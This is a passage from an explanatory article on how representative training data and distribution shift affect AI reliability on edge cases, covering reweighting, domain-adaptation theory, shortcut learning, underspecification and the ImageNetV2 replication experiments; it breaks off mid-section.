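# Representative training data and the reliability of AI systems on edge cases and unexpected inputs

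## What representative training data and edge cases are

Most current AI systems learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Developers collect cases, such as photographs of moles with their diagnoses, and adjust a mathematical model until its outputs match the recorded answers. The finished system is then used on new cases, and its reliability on them depends a good deal on how they relate to the collected ones. Training data are representative, loosely speaking, when they resemble the cases the system will be used on. An edge case is a rare input, or a rare combination of ordinary conditions, that still lies within the system's intended use, such as a melanoma under a toenail or, for a driverless car, a cyclist at night in heavy snow. Even a very large training set may contain few or no such cases.

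### How developers fit and score a model

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and large models have billions of them. For every training example a second formula, the loss function, measures how bad the model's output is against the recorded answer. Training adjusts the parameters to bring down the average loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{loss}\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

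Here $f$ is the model, $x_i$ an input, $y_i$ its recorded answer and $n$ the number of examples. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, presents this average as a practical substitute for the expected loss over the whole population of cases, which the developer wants to minimize. Averaging explains much of the trouble with rare inputs. If a kind of case makes up 1% of the examples, it contributes 1% of the terms, so training can settle on parameters that work well for the other 99% and badly for that kind. A kind of case with no examples contributes no terms. The model still produces an output for it, but training did not directly push that output to be correct.

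A low loss on the training examples proves little, because a model with enough parameters can memorise them. Developers therefore hold out part of the data, fit the model on the rest and score it on the held-out part. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. It works well against memorisation, but the held-out cases usually come from the same dataset as the training cases. A random split makes the two parts resemble each other whether or not either resembles the cases the model will meet in use. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, point out that a "representative" test set in this sense is representative only of the original dataset. A model can do well on it and still have learned a pattern that fails on other data.

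The training distribution is the mix of cases, and their frequencies, from which the training data came. The deployment distribution is the mix the system receives in use. A score on held-out data predicts performance in use only to the extent that those data resemble the deployment distribution. The statistician David Hand, quoted by Chasalow and Levy, called the usual assumption that the two distributions match "perhaps more often incorrect than correct".

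Dive into Deep Learning describes a start-up that ran into this problem while developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. The company had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it took blood from university students instead. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption. It would also have scored well on held-out samples from the same patients and students. In a clinic, though, the test would have had to separate sick older men from healthy older men. Age was a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in the world at large.

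The same gap affects benchmarks, the question sets developers use to compare language models. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ clearly on the first measure but not on the second. Even the second measure covers only questions like those in the benchmark, which may be quite different from what users ask. Princeton University's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment to the agency, mentions a growing number of field reports in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) did not perform in practice as their benchmark scores had suggested.

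### Two meanings of "representative"

Statisticians have argued over the word "representative" for more than a century. In 1979 and 1980, William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four papers on its uses. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) takes six of these uses from the first two papers: praise for the data, the absence of selection, a miniature of the population, a typical specimen, coverage of the population's variety, and a vague term that the writer later makes exact by describing the sampling method. *Statistics and language* counts nine uses across all four papers. One sampling statistician, in the blog discussion *Emilio Laca writes* (2023), would drop the term because the sampling literature has no formal definition of it. Chasalow and Levy advise only that it "can rarely stand alone".

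The two senses of "representative" that matter most for AI systems are miniature and coverage, and they require different data. Data are a miniature of a population when they match its real proportions, so if 3% of patients are children, 3% of the records are too. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard call this reflection. Data have coverage when they include enough of every relevant kind of case, whatever its natural share. This may require a developer to oversample the rare kinds, that is, to collect more of them than chance would supply. Writers often conflate the two senses. *Predictive Representativity* (2025), a paper on skin cancer detection, puts them under a single "coverage/miniature-population" heading. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reviewed 108 papers that introduced new datasets at a leading machine learning conference in 2021 and found that 61% appealed to coverage and 14% to a miniature, while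 about 9% simply asserted that the data were representative. The European Union has since made "sufficiently representative" data a legal requirement.

Aviation engineers distinguish between "representativeness", which is whether data follow a prescribed distribution, and "completeness", which is whether they span the combinations of operating conditions (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*). A dataset can have either property without the other.

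The two properties also require different knowledge. A developer must know a population's proportions to match them, and the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) concludes that nobody can demonstrate a match with a population whose distribution is unknown. For that situation, Stefani and colleagues propose falling back on real-world records if they exist, then reference simulations, then a physically plausible assumption, then expert judgement. Coverage doesn't require frequencies, but it requires a list of the kinds of case that matter, and such lists grow quickly. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations. Matching proportions and ensuring coverage will both miss any situation that nobody thought to list.

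Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compared two ways of sampling training data from US census records. They fitted models that predict a person's income from nine features, such as age, education and hours worked, using data from California alone. One type of sample matched California's proportions across 54 combinations of age band, sex and race. The other, a coverage sample, favoured people whose records lay far from most others, so unusual profiles were much more common than in the population. Each sample contained 31,306 people. When tested on other Californians, the proportional samples had a lower mean squared error, 0.79 against 0.83. When tested on the remaining 49 states and Puerto Rico, the coverage samples did better in 41 of the 50 places, and by 4% on average across all 50. Within California, they also narrowed the disparity in predictions between White and Native American residents.

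These effects are modest, and they come from linear regression, a simple type of model that cannot fit every part of a population well at once. A more flexible model might face a smaller trade-off. Still, the experiment makes it hard to call either sample the representative one without specifying the purpose.

Developers can sometimes build a dataset that is representative and also contains extra rare cases. Chasalow and Levy trace the idea to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman, which applied the word "representative" to the sampling method instead of the sample. In the theory that grew from it, a survey may select members of a small group at a higher rate if the surveyor knows each person's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. This works well for a test set, because the extra rare cases allow a separate score for each group and the weights recover the overall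 score. It helps less in training, because weighting rare cases back down also returns them to their small share of the average loss. Weighting also can't make up for a group that the sample missed entirely.

Representative data match the deployment distribution in the respects that matter for the intended use. Anyone who applies this working definition has to say whether they mean proportions or coverage. The match also holds only for a particular place and time. *Predictive Representativity* claims that perfect representativeness in one population "says nothing about performance" in another. That is too strong when the two populations are known to be similar, but it is a sensible starting assumption when nobody has checked.

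### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the deployment distribution. Textbooks divide it by what has changed.

In covariate shift, the frequency of different inputs changes, but the correct answer for each input stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the training data contained no images like it.

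In label shift, outcomes become more or less common, but each outcome still looks the same. Influenza, for example, is far rarer in summer than in winter but causes much the same symptoms. A model trained on winter patients will tend to diagnose it too often in summer.

Concept shift is a change in the right answer for the same recorded input. Americans in different regions call the same soft drink by different names, so a translation system trained on one region's usage would choose the wrong word in another.

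If $x$ is the input and $y$ is the right answer, covariate shift changes $P(x)$ but not $P(y \mid x)$, label shift changes $P(y)$ but not $P(x \mid y)$, and concept shift changes $P(y \mid x)$. The three shifts call for different remedies. More examples of the newly common inputs can help with covariate shift, and adjusting for the new outcome rates can help with label shift. After concept shift, the old answers are wrong, so developers need new ones. Concept shift is also easy to miss because it can occur without any change in the inputs. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the documentation of a data-testing toolkit, notes that all three often occur together.

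### Edge cases, unfamiliar inputs and attacks

An edge case is an input that is rare within a system's intended use, while an out-of-distribution input is of a kind absent or nearly absent from the training data. An input can be both. For a skin cancer detector, a melanoma under a toenail is an edge case whatever the training data contain, and it is also out-of-distribution if they contain nothing like it. A photograph of a carpet is out-of-distribution but not an edge case, because carpets are outside the detector's intended use. The system should give the patient with the toenail melanoma a correct answer or a referral to a doctor, but it only needs to decline to classify the carpet.

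Out-of-distribution inputs also differ from distribution shift in scale. Shift concerns the whole stream of cases, and DataEval warns that a batch of data can pass a test for shift even when it contains anomalous inputs, if they are too few to affect the statistics.

A deliberate attack is an input that someone has designed or searched for to make the system fail, such as an image with pixel changes too small for a person to notice. How often an input occurs in ordinary use is a poor guide to whether the system will face it in an attack, because the attacker chooses the input. The line between attacks and ordinary inputs is sometimes unclear, as when spammers reword their messages to get past a filter. But representative data address inputs that arise without intent to cause failure, and attacks are a separate subject.

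### Measures of accuracy, and what an average can conceal

Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are right. Precision is the share of a system's positive findings that are right, such as the share of moles it flags as melanoma that are melanoma. Recall is the share of real positives that the system finds. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to systems that give each case a score. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect separation. Worst-group accuracy is the system's accuracy on the group of cases where that accuracy is lowest.

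*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) uses a skin cancer app that claims 99.8% accuracy to show why accuracy can mislead. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answers "no melanoma" could be about as accurate, even though it would miss every case and so have a recall of zero.

Averages can conceal the failure of a whole group in the same way. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases, of which 200, or 2%, come from patients whose clinic uses an older camera. The system is right on all 9,800 other cases and wrong on all 200 of these. Overall accuracy is

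$$0.98 \times 100\% + 0.02 \times 0\% = 98\%.$$

Worst-group accuracy is 0%. The test data may match the real proportions exactly, so they are representative in the sense of reflection, and the 98% correctly describes the average case. If the system moves to a region where 30% of patients attend clinics with the older camera, accuracy falls to 70%, though the system itself is unchanged.

A small proportional test set might not reveal the problem. A random draw of 100 cases has about a 13% chance of including nobody from the group. A draw of 500 would include about ten, enough to expose a total failure but far too few to measure a partial one. If the system were right half the time, the margin of error would be around 30 percentage points either way, compared with about five for 400 oversampled cases. These tests all require records of which camera took each picture. Testing is harder when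 groups are combinations of traits. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that developers who balance a test set on sex and on ethnicity separately can still end up with a poor estimate for Black women.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers study these problems through mathematical theory, controlled experiments and external validation. They can use theory to work out which assumptions allow performance to carry over from one distribution to another, and how large the error can get when those assumptions fail. To test whether the data themselves cause a drop in performance, researchers run controlled experiments in which they change the training or test data for an image classifier or a language model and hold the rest fixed, though this makes the conditions somewhat artificial. In external validation, they test a finished system on data from a place or period that played no part in building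 it. Such studies at new hospitals measure how much performance carries over to a real new setting, but often don't show why the rest was lost.

Audits of face recognition compare error rates between demographic groups, so they can find failures that don't show up in an overall score. Incident records from driverless taxis show which unusual situations went wrong on real roads, but they can show how often this happens only if someone has also counted the miles driven. Engineers test edge cases before release and use detectors for unfamiliar inputs to try to catch such failures before they do harm. Laws and standards specify what a developer has to demonstrate and to whom, but they are not evidence that a system is reliable.

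## What theory can and cannot guarantee when data differ

Before release, a developer usually has labelled cases (inputs with correct answers) from the training distribution and at best some unlabelled inputs from deployment. Learning theorists have worked out what developers can infer from these data about errors in deployment. If training and deployment differ only in the proportions of each kind of case, the developer can often calculate the deployment error. If some kinds of case are missing from the training data, the developer can't do this without making assumptions about them.

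### Reweighting for covariate shift

Let $L(x)$ be a model's average loss on input $x$. It depends only on the model and on the right answers for $x$, which covariate shift leaves unchanged, so it is the same in training and in use. The expected loss in deployment is therefore

$$\sum_x p_{\text{deploy}}(x)\,L(x)=\sum_x p_{\text{train}}(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{deploy}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\,L(x).$$

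The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution that weights each case by the ratio $w(x)=p_{\text{deploy}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$, called the importance weight. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) proposed using this weight to fit statistical models, and it works equally well for correcting a held-out test score.

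Suppose a pedestrian detector makes errors on 2% of daytime images and 20% of night images, and night images are much rarer in the test data than in use.

| | Error | Share of test data | Share of use | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 2% | 95% | 60% | 0.60/0.95 ≈ 0.63 |
| Night | 20% | 5% | 40% | 0.40/0.05 = 8 |

The error rate is 2% on daytime images and 20% on night images. Night images make up 5% of the test data but 40% of the images in use, so the error is $0.95 \times 2\% + 0.05 \times 20\% = 2.9\%$ on the test data and $0.60 \times 2\% + 0.40 \times 20\% = 9.2\%$ in use. If the developer counts each daytime test image 0.63 times and each night test image 8 times, the test data also give 9.2%.

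The correction costs precision. If there are 1,000 test images, only 50 show night scenes, and those 50 now determine 40% of the estimate. A result in Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), *A theory of learning from different domains*, implies that the 1,000 weighted cases are worth about as much as

$$\frac{1000}{0.6^2/0.95+0.4^2/0.05}\approx 279$$

unweighted ones. Even this is generous here, because the formula treats errors as equally variable by day and by night, and night errors vary more. The margin of error around the 9.2% is about 4.5 percentage points either way. With 1,000 images drawn from actual use it would be under 2.

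With no night images in the test data, the night weight is 0.40 divided by zero, which is undefined. Errors at night can't be estimated from daytime images, so the deployment error could be anywhere from 1.2%, if the detector is perfect at night, to 41.2%, if it is always wrong. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes this lack of coverage as typical of many modern problems, in which each input consists of very many numbers, such as pixel values. A developer who weights by "day" and "night" avoids the difficulty only by treating all night images as interchangeable.

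Weights matter less in training than one might expect. If some setting of the model's parameters gives the right probabilities for every input, that setting has the lowest expected loss on any mix of inputs, so unweighted training will find it with enough data (Tian, 2024, *Lecture 3*, following Shimodaira). Weights help when the model is too simple to fit different kinds of input at once, such as day and night. The linear regression in Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard's census experiment was such a model.

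### Label shift and the value of a positive result

When label shift makes a disease rarer, a positive test result becomes less reliable, even if the disease still looks the same. Take a medical test with a sensitivity, or recall, of 80% and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it clears 90% of healthy patients. By Bayes' rule, at prevalence $\pi$ its precision, which doctors call its positive predictive value, is

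$$\frac{0.8\,\pi}{0.8\,\pi+0.1\,(1-\pi)}.$$

At a hospital where 20% of patients have the disease, 200 of every 1,000 are sick. The test finds 160 of them and wrongly flags 80 of the 800 healthy patients, so 160 of 240 positive results are correct, or 67%. At a hospital where 2% of patients have the disease, the test finds 16 of every 20 sick patients and wrongly flags 98 of every 980 healthy ones, so only 16 of 114 positive results are correct, or 14%.

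The test hasn't changed, and its overall accuracy rises from 88% to 89.8% because it does better on healthy patients and there are now more of them. A hospital that watched only accuracy would miss the problem. The same problem can affect alarms for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

If the new prevalence is known, the doctor can correct the odds of disease by multiplying them by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old. The second hospital may be able to work out its prevalence without any diagnoses, from the share of patients the test flags. The test flags 24% of patients at the first hospital and 11.4% at the second. If its sensitivity and specificity are the same at both, 11.4% corresponds to a prevalence of 2%.

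That calculation fails if the second hospital sees patients earlier, when their symptoms are fainter. A prevalence of 4% and a sensitivity of 45% would also produce 11.4% positive results, but the test would then miss over half of the sick patients. The hospital cannot tell the two situations apart using the test results alone, so it needs confirmed diagnoses.

### A bound on the error in use

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues also proved a more general result, which assumes neither covariate shift nor label shift. It applies to yes-or-no classification by a model $h$ from some class $H$, such as all networks of a given design:

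$$\varepsilon_{\text{deploy}}(h)\le\varepsilon_{\text{train}}(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}+\lambda.$$

The first term, $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}(h)$, is the model's error rate on new cases from the training distribution. A held-out test estimates it.

The divergence $d_{H\Delta H}$ measures how different the two sets of inputs are from the point of view of this class of models. Take any two models in $H$ and compare how often they disagree on training inputs with how often they disagree on deployment inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference that any pair can produce. Measuring disagreement takes no right answers, so unlabelled inputs are enough. An estimate from $m$ inputs on each side adds a sampling term to the bound,

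$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $v$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how many patterns the class can fit, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. This term shrinks as $m$ grows.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of errors on the training and deployment distributions that any single model in $H$ can reach. If $\lambda$ is large, no model in $H$ does well on both distributions.

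To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the model that achieves $\lambda$. In deployment, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in deployment exceeds their rate in training by at most half the divergence. In training, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

To estimate $\lambda$, a developer has to know how well $h^*$ does in deployment, which requires deployment labels. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of those labels to estimate $\lambda$ accurately would not have needed to adapt a model from other data. In their own experiments, which classified Amazon product reviews as positive or negative, they ignored $\lambda$ because they judged it negligible. Words such as "excellent" carry the same sentiment for books and for frying pans, so one model can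 probably classify both well. This judgement is reasonable, but it comes from knowledge of the task, not from the bound.

Those experiments used a classifier's success at telling one product category's reviews from another's as an approximate measure of divergence. Models trained on categories further from clothing by this measure had higher error rates on clothing reviews. The ordering was useful, but the numerical bounds were not, since for books and DVDs the distance term alone was well above one half, which allowed for an error rate worse than random guessing. A high bound also doesn't prove that a model will fail, because its actual error may be far lower.

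The theory is clearer on how to collect data. With values close to those of the review experiment, it implies that once a developer has about 3,130 labelled cases from deployment, adding any number of training cases from the other distribution weakens the guarantee. The extra cases reduce random error but add a bias that more of them cannot remove.

### What no algorithm can guarantee

Domain adaptation means learning from labelled data in one distribution in order to predict in another. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that, even under covariate shift, neither a small divergence term nor a small $\lambda$ term in the bound is enough on its own to guarantee success, even if the algorithm can study the unlabelled deployment inputs.

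In one example, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. The training inputs are the odd multiples of a tiny step, and the right answer for all of them is 0. The deployment inputs are the even multiples, and their right answer is 1. Covariate shift requires that no input's right answer change between training and deployment, and this holds because no input occurs in both. The two sets are so finely interleaved that the divergence between them, measured for a simple threshold model, is close to zero. Yet a threshold that is perfect on the training data is wrong on almost every deployment case.

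The general proof compares two possible worlds with the same labelled training data and the same unlabelled deployment inputs. The correct answers for those deployment inputs are all 1 in one world and all 0 in the other. An algorithm gets identical data in both worlds, so it returns the same model, and that model's error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%. Its error rate is therefore at least 50% in at least one world, and collecting more data of the same kind will not help.

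Ben-David and colleagues also found a pair of tasks on which reweighting has opposite effects. Training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and deployment inputs all lie above, say, 0.95. The model can only choose a cut-off, answering 1 below it and 0 above it. In the training data, the right answer is 1 everywhere except between 0.85 and 0.95, where it is 0. Unweighted training puts the cut-off at 0.85, so the model answers 0 to every deployment case. Reweighted training uses only the examples above 0.95, so the model learns to answer 1 there. If the right answers in deployment are the same as in training, reweighting cuts the error from 100% to almost zero. If they have flipped, reweighting raises it from zero to almost 100%. The second task is a case of concept shift, so it doesn't contradict the derivation of the weights. But the developer has the same data in both tasks and cannot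 tell them apart.

These examples are contrived, and the same paper acknowledges that domain adaptation clearly works in practice, for animals and people as well as machines. Real photographs that look alike usually show the same thing, and a developer who assumes so can rule out the odd-and-even trick. But this is an extra assumption, and a stronger one than covariate shift, which requires only that the same input keeps the same answer. Realistic data hardly ever contain the same input twice, so covariate shift alone is little help in predicting the answers for new inputs. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions the amount of data required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also found settings in which unlabelled deployment inputs provably help and can replace most of the labelled ones.

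A popular family of methods trains a network to convert inputs from training and deployment data into similar internal representations, in the hope that a model accurate on the training data will also be accurate in deployment. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a simple counterexample in which the representations match and the training error is low, but the model still fails in deployment because inputs with matching representations can have different correct answers.

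### Shortcuts and underspecification

The impossibility results show that failure is possible, but not how ordinary systems come to fail. They commonly fail by learning shortcuts. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers put the shapes in other positions, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned the positions rather than the shapes.

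At least three rules would have classified the training images correctly: judging by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in those images favours the rule people would choose. The bound describes this case well, because the shape and position rules always agree on the training images but disagree on half of the images once position is random. The divergence is therefore at least 1, and half of that is enough to allow for the network's 50% error.

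Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise each hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. It could therefore predict reasonably well without learning much about pneumonia. More data of the same kind would still have contained the token. Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large datasets usually allow many such shortcuts, although the network's design matters too. A convolutional network applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image, so it could not have used the position rule for stars and moons.

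Sometimes a shortcut is the best rule for the training data. Doctors may draw ink marks around moles that worry them, and a model that uses the ink will beat one that does not, until it is tested on unmarked moles. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use "underspecification" for a different problem, in which many models do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. The training process then picks one of them more or less arbitrarily.

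A simple example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average time $D$ that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta-1/D$, so early case counts determine only this difference, and many pairs of values fit them equally well. Two such pairs can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude, and the starting point of the fitting procedure determines which pair it returns.

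To look for the same effect in practical systems, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on the standard test and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs. A copy's accuracy on the standard test hardly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated versions. The spread varied a good deal with the type of change, and was only 0.2 points for photographs of objects in unusual settings. Individual answers were less stable than average accuracy. On the categories shared by both tests, two copies disagreed on about 25% of the standard photographs and 51% of those with unusual settings. The divergence term measures changes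 in this kind of disagreement.

Researchers tested ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies' scores varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The researchers also built 1,000 genetic scores, a simpler type of model, to predict eye pressure. Each used a different choice among closely correlated genetic variants. The genetic scores all performed about equally well on British participants, but their performance varied widely on participants classed as "non-British". The correlation between their performance on the two groups was only 0.135.

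These were stress tests, not observations of systems in use, so they do not show how often underspecification causes harm. They do weaken the common inference that if one trained model does well in a test at a new site, a retrained copy with the same overall score will too.

### Why rare cases need their own examples

Shortcuts and underspecification can affect common cases as well as rare ones. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) gives a reason rare cases are hard even when the training and deployment distributions are identical. Feldman treats each class of inputs as a mixture of many kinds. Pictures of birds, for example, divide by species, angle and background. A few kinds are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. The key assumption is that an algorithm often can't predict the answer for a kind of input until it has seen at least one example of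 it.

In a sample of $n$ cases, some kinds of case appear exactly once. Such an example may come from a kind with a frequency of around $1/n$, which will probably turn up again in use, or from a kind so rare that it will practically never return. One example is not enough to tell the two apart. An algorithm that ignores all these examples as noise loses the useful ones, so the best policy is to memorise them all, sometimes including mislabelled ones. Feldman counts an answer as memorised if the model gives it when the example is in the training data and probably would not if the example were removed.

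Representative training data can still miss some kinds of case. Feldman calculates the effect for 50,000 kinds of case and 50,000 training examples, where the frequency of the $i$-th most common kind is proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the training examples are then the only one of their kind, and an algorithm that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable. With ten equally common answers, the lowest achievable error rate is about 15%, because about 17% of new cases belong to kinds missing from the training data, and any algorithm has to guess on those.

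Zheng and Jiang (2022) were the first to test the theory directly on language tasks, in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, following earlier work on images. A 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, reports that the image and language studies both support the theory, but that it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets.

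The assumption that each kind needs its own example is also too strict for some edge cases. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) proved that a linear model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, can learn certain features from one example each and then predict correctly when they occur together for the first time. They also trained networks to add three handwritten digits, with the digit 9 made rare. A network that processed each digit separately before adding was accurate on unseen combinations, while one that took in all three images together did much worse.

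For a driverless car, this suggests that separate examples of cyclists, darkness and snow might sometimes be enough for the car to handle a cyclist on a snowy night. But the digits in a sum don't affect one another's appearance, whereas snow and darkness can hide the cyclist. When conditions interact like this, the developer probably needs examples of the combination.

### Variables missing from the data

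Reweighting can correct only for differences that somebody recorded. Suppose the pedestrian detector's 20% error rate at night is an average of 15% on lit roads and 40% on unlit ones, with lit roads making up 80% of the night test images. If only half of night driving in actual use is on lit roads, the night error rate is 27.5% and the overall rate is 12.2%. A developer who recorded the time of day but not the lighting would still calculate an overall rate of 9.2%. Statisticians call this gap omitted variable bias.

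Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, apply this idea to text. A variable can be missing because it was never in the text, such as who wrote it or who labelled it. It can also be lost when a model converts the text into numbers, even though a human reader would notice it. They start from a standard estimate of deployment loss that combines importance weights with a prediction of the loss on each text, and show that omitted variables can shift this estimate by at most

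$$\rho\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu.$$

From the data, the developer can calculate $\sigma$, which measures how badly the recorded variables predict the model's loss, and $\nu$, which grows as the importance weights become more uneven. For day and night, $\nu^2$ is about 3.58, the same factor by which 1,000 test cases shrank to 279. The other three factors depend on variables missing from the data, so the developer cannot calculate them. The factor $C_Y$ is how much the missing variables would improve the prediction of the loss, $C_D$ is how much they would add to the weights, and $\rho$ reflects how closely these two contributions are correlated. The developer can hide a recorded variable, see how much it mattered and use that as a guide, but this assumes that the missing variables are no more important than the known ones.

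Lin and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI, on competition mathematics problems and altered versions of them. The standard estimate was too optimistic both for lightly altered problems and for those whose logic had changed. They then raised the assumed strength of the omitted variables until the worst-case estimate matched the true score. This step required the correct answers to the altered problems, so it could measure the omitted variables' effect only afterward. It also relies on their expectation that GPT-4.1 had seen the original problems in training.

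They also trained models to minimize the worst-case loss, but these were linear models using features derived mostly from word lists, not large language models. On two real datasets, accuracy in the new setting first improved as the assumed strength rose and then got worse. The best value was about 0.8 for rating the emotional tone of sentences and about 0.06 for detecting hate speech. A developer without labels from the new setting would have had little basis for choosing a value, and a poor choice can cancel the benefit. The result supports the claim that standard adjustments can be overconfident for language models, but it doesn't yet provide a reliable correction for current ones.

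Each guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about deployment that cannot be verified from the training data, such as stable answers, stable symptoms, a small $\lambda$ or a limit on what is missing. Labelled cases from deployment can replace much of this guesswork. For the pedestrian detector, a random sample of 400 labelled images from actual use would measure the overall error to within about 3 percentage points. This estimate would be more precise than the one from the 1,000 reweighted test images, and the sample would include the unlit roads even if nobody had recorded the lighting.

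## Controlled experiments on image recognition

Researchers in image recognition have used controlled experiments to measure how much accuracy real systems lose when their data change, which theory does not predict. Most of the experiments below date from 2019 to 2022, and their networks are old by today's standards. The experiments are still useful because they can separate the effect of the data from other causes.

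### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set for ImageNet, trying to keep the method the same as the original. Networks tested on ImageNet sort photographs into 1,000 classes, such as "goldfish" or "throne". ImageNet's makers had searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for each class and paid online workers to pick out the photographs that showed it.

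Recht and colleagues searched Flickr again for photographs uploaded in about the same period. They showed workers grids of 48 candidates with the original instructions, and at least ten workers judged each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who accept it. The researchers included some original test images in the grids to learn how selection frequencies were spread within each class, then drew ten new images per class with the same spread. They intended the resulting 10,000 images, known as ImageNetV2, to be representative of the original test set in the sense of matching its proportions.

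The networks' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking of the networks hardly changed. On a similar rebuild of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

Recht and colleagues split such a drop into three parts. Let $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ be a model's error on the original and new test images, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ its error on the distributions behind them. Then

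$$L_{S'}-L_S=(L_{S'}-L_{D'})+(L_{D'}-L_D)+(L_D-L_S).$$

Chance in the selection of new images cannot explain the drop in accuracy, because with 10,000 images the margin of error is at most about 1 point. Another possible cause is overfitting to the original test images, which researchers had used for years to choose between models. If this were the main cause, the newest models should have gained least on the new images. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the original test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet, and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. These figures don't rule out overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount. Recht and colleagues thought a more likely cause was a difference between the original and new image distributions that they had failed to remove.

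They had some direct evidence for this, because they drew three versions of the ImageNet test set from the same pool of candidates.

| Version of the new test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Only images above 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Most-selected images in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers checked the labels in all three versions by hand, but accuracy still varied by 14 points depending on the version, about the same as the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks since AlexNet. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) supports the same interpretation. It scores each image by how easily a model confuses it with other classes, and finds that shifted test sets contain more of the easily confused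 images.

### How much of the drop is real?

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching step. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of an image's selection frequency. An ImageNet image that scores 0.75 probably has a higher true value, because ImageNet's makers had already filtered out doubtful images. An image with the same score from the unfiltered Flickr pool is more likely to have scored too high by chance. The Flickr images are therefore of lower quality, on average, than ImageNet images with equal scores.

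In a simplified model of the process, the share of the new test set that follows the intended distribution is

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta},$$

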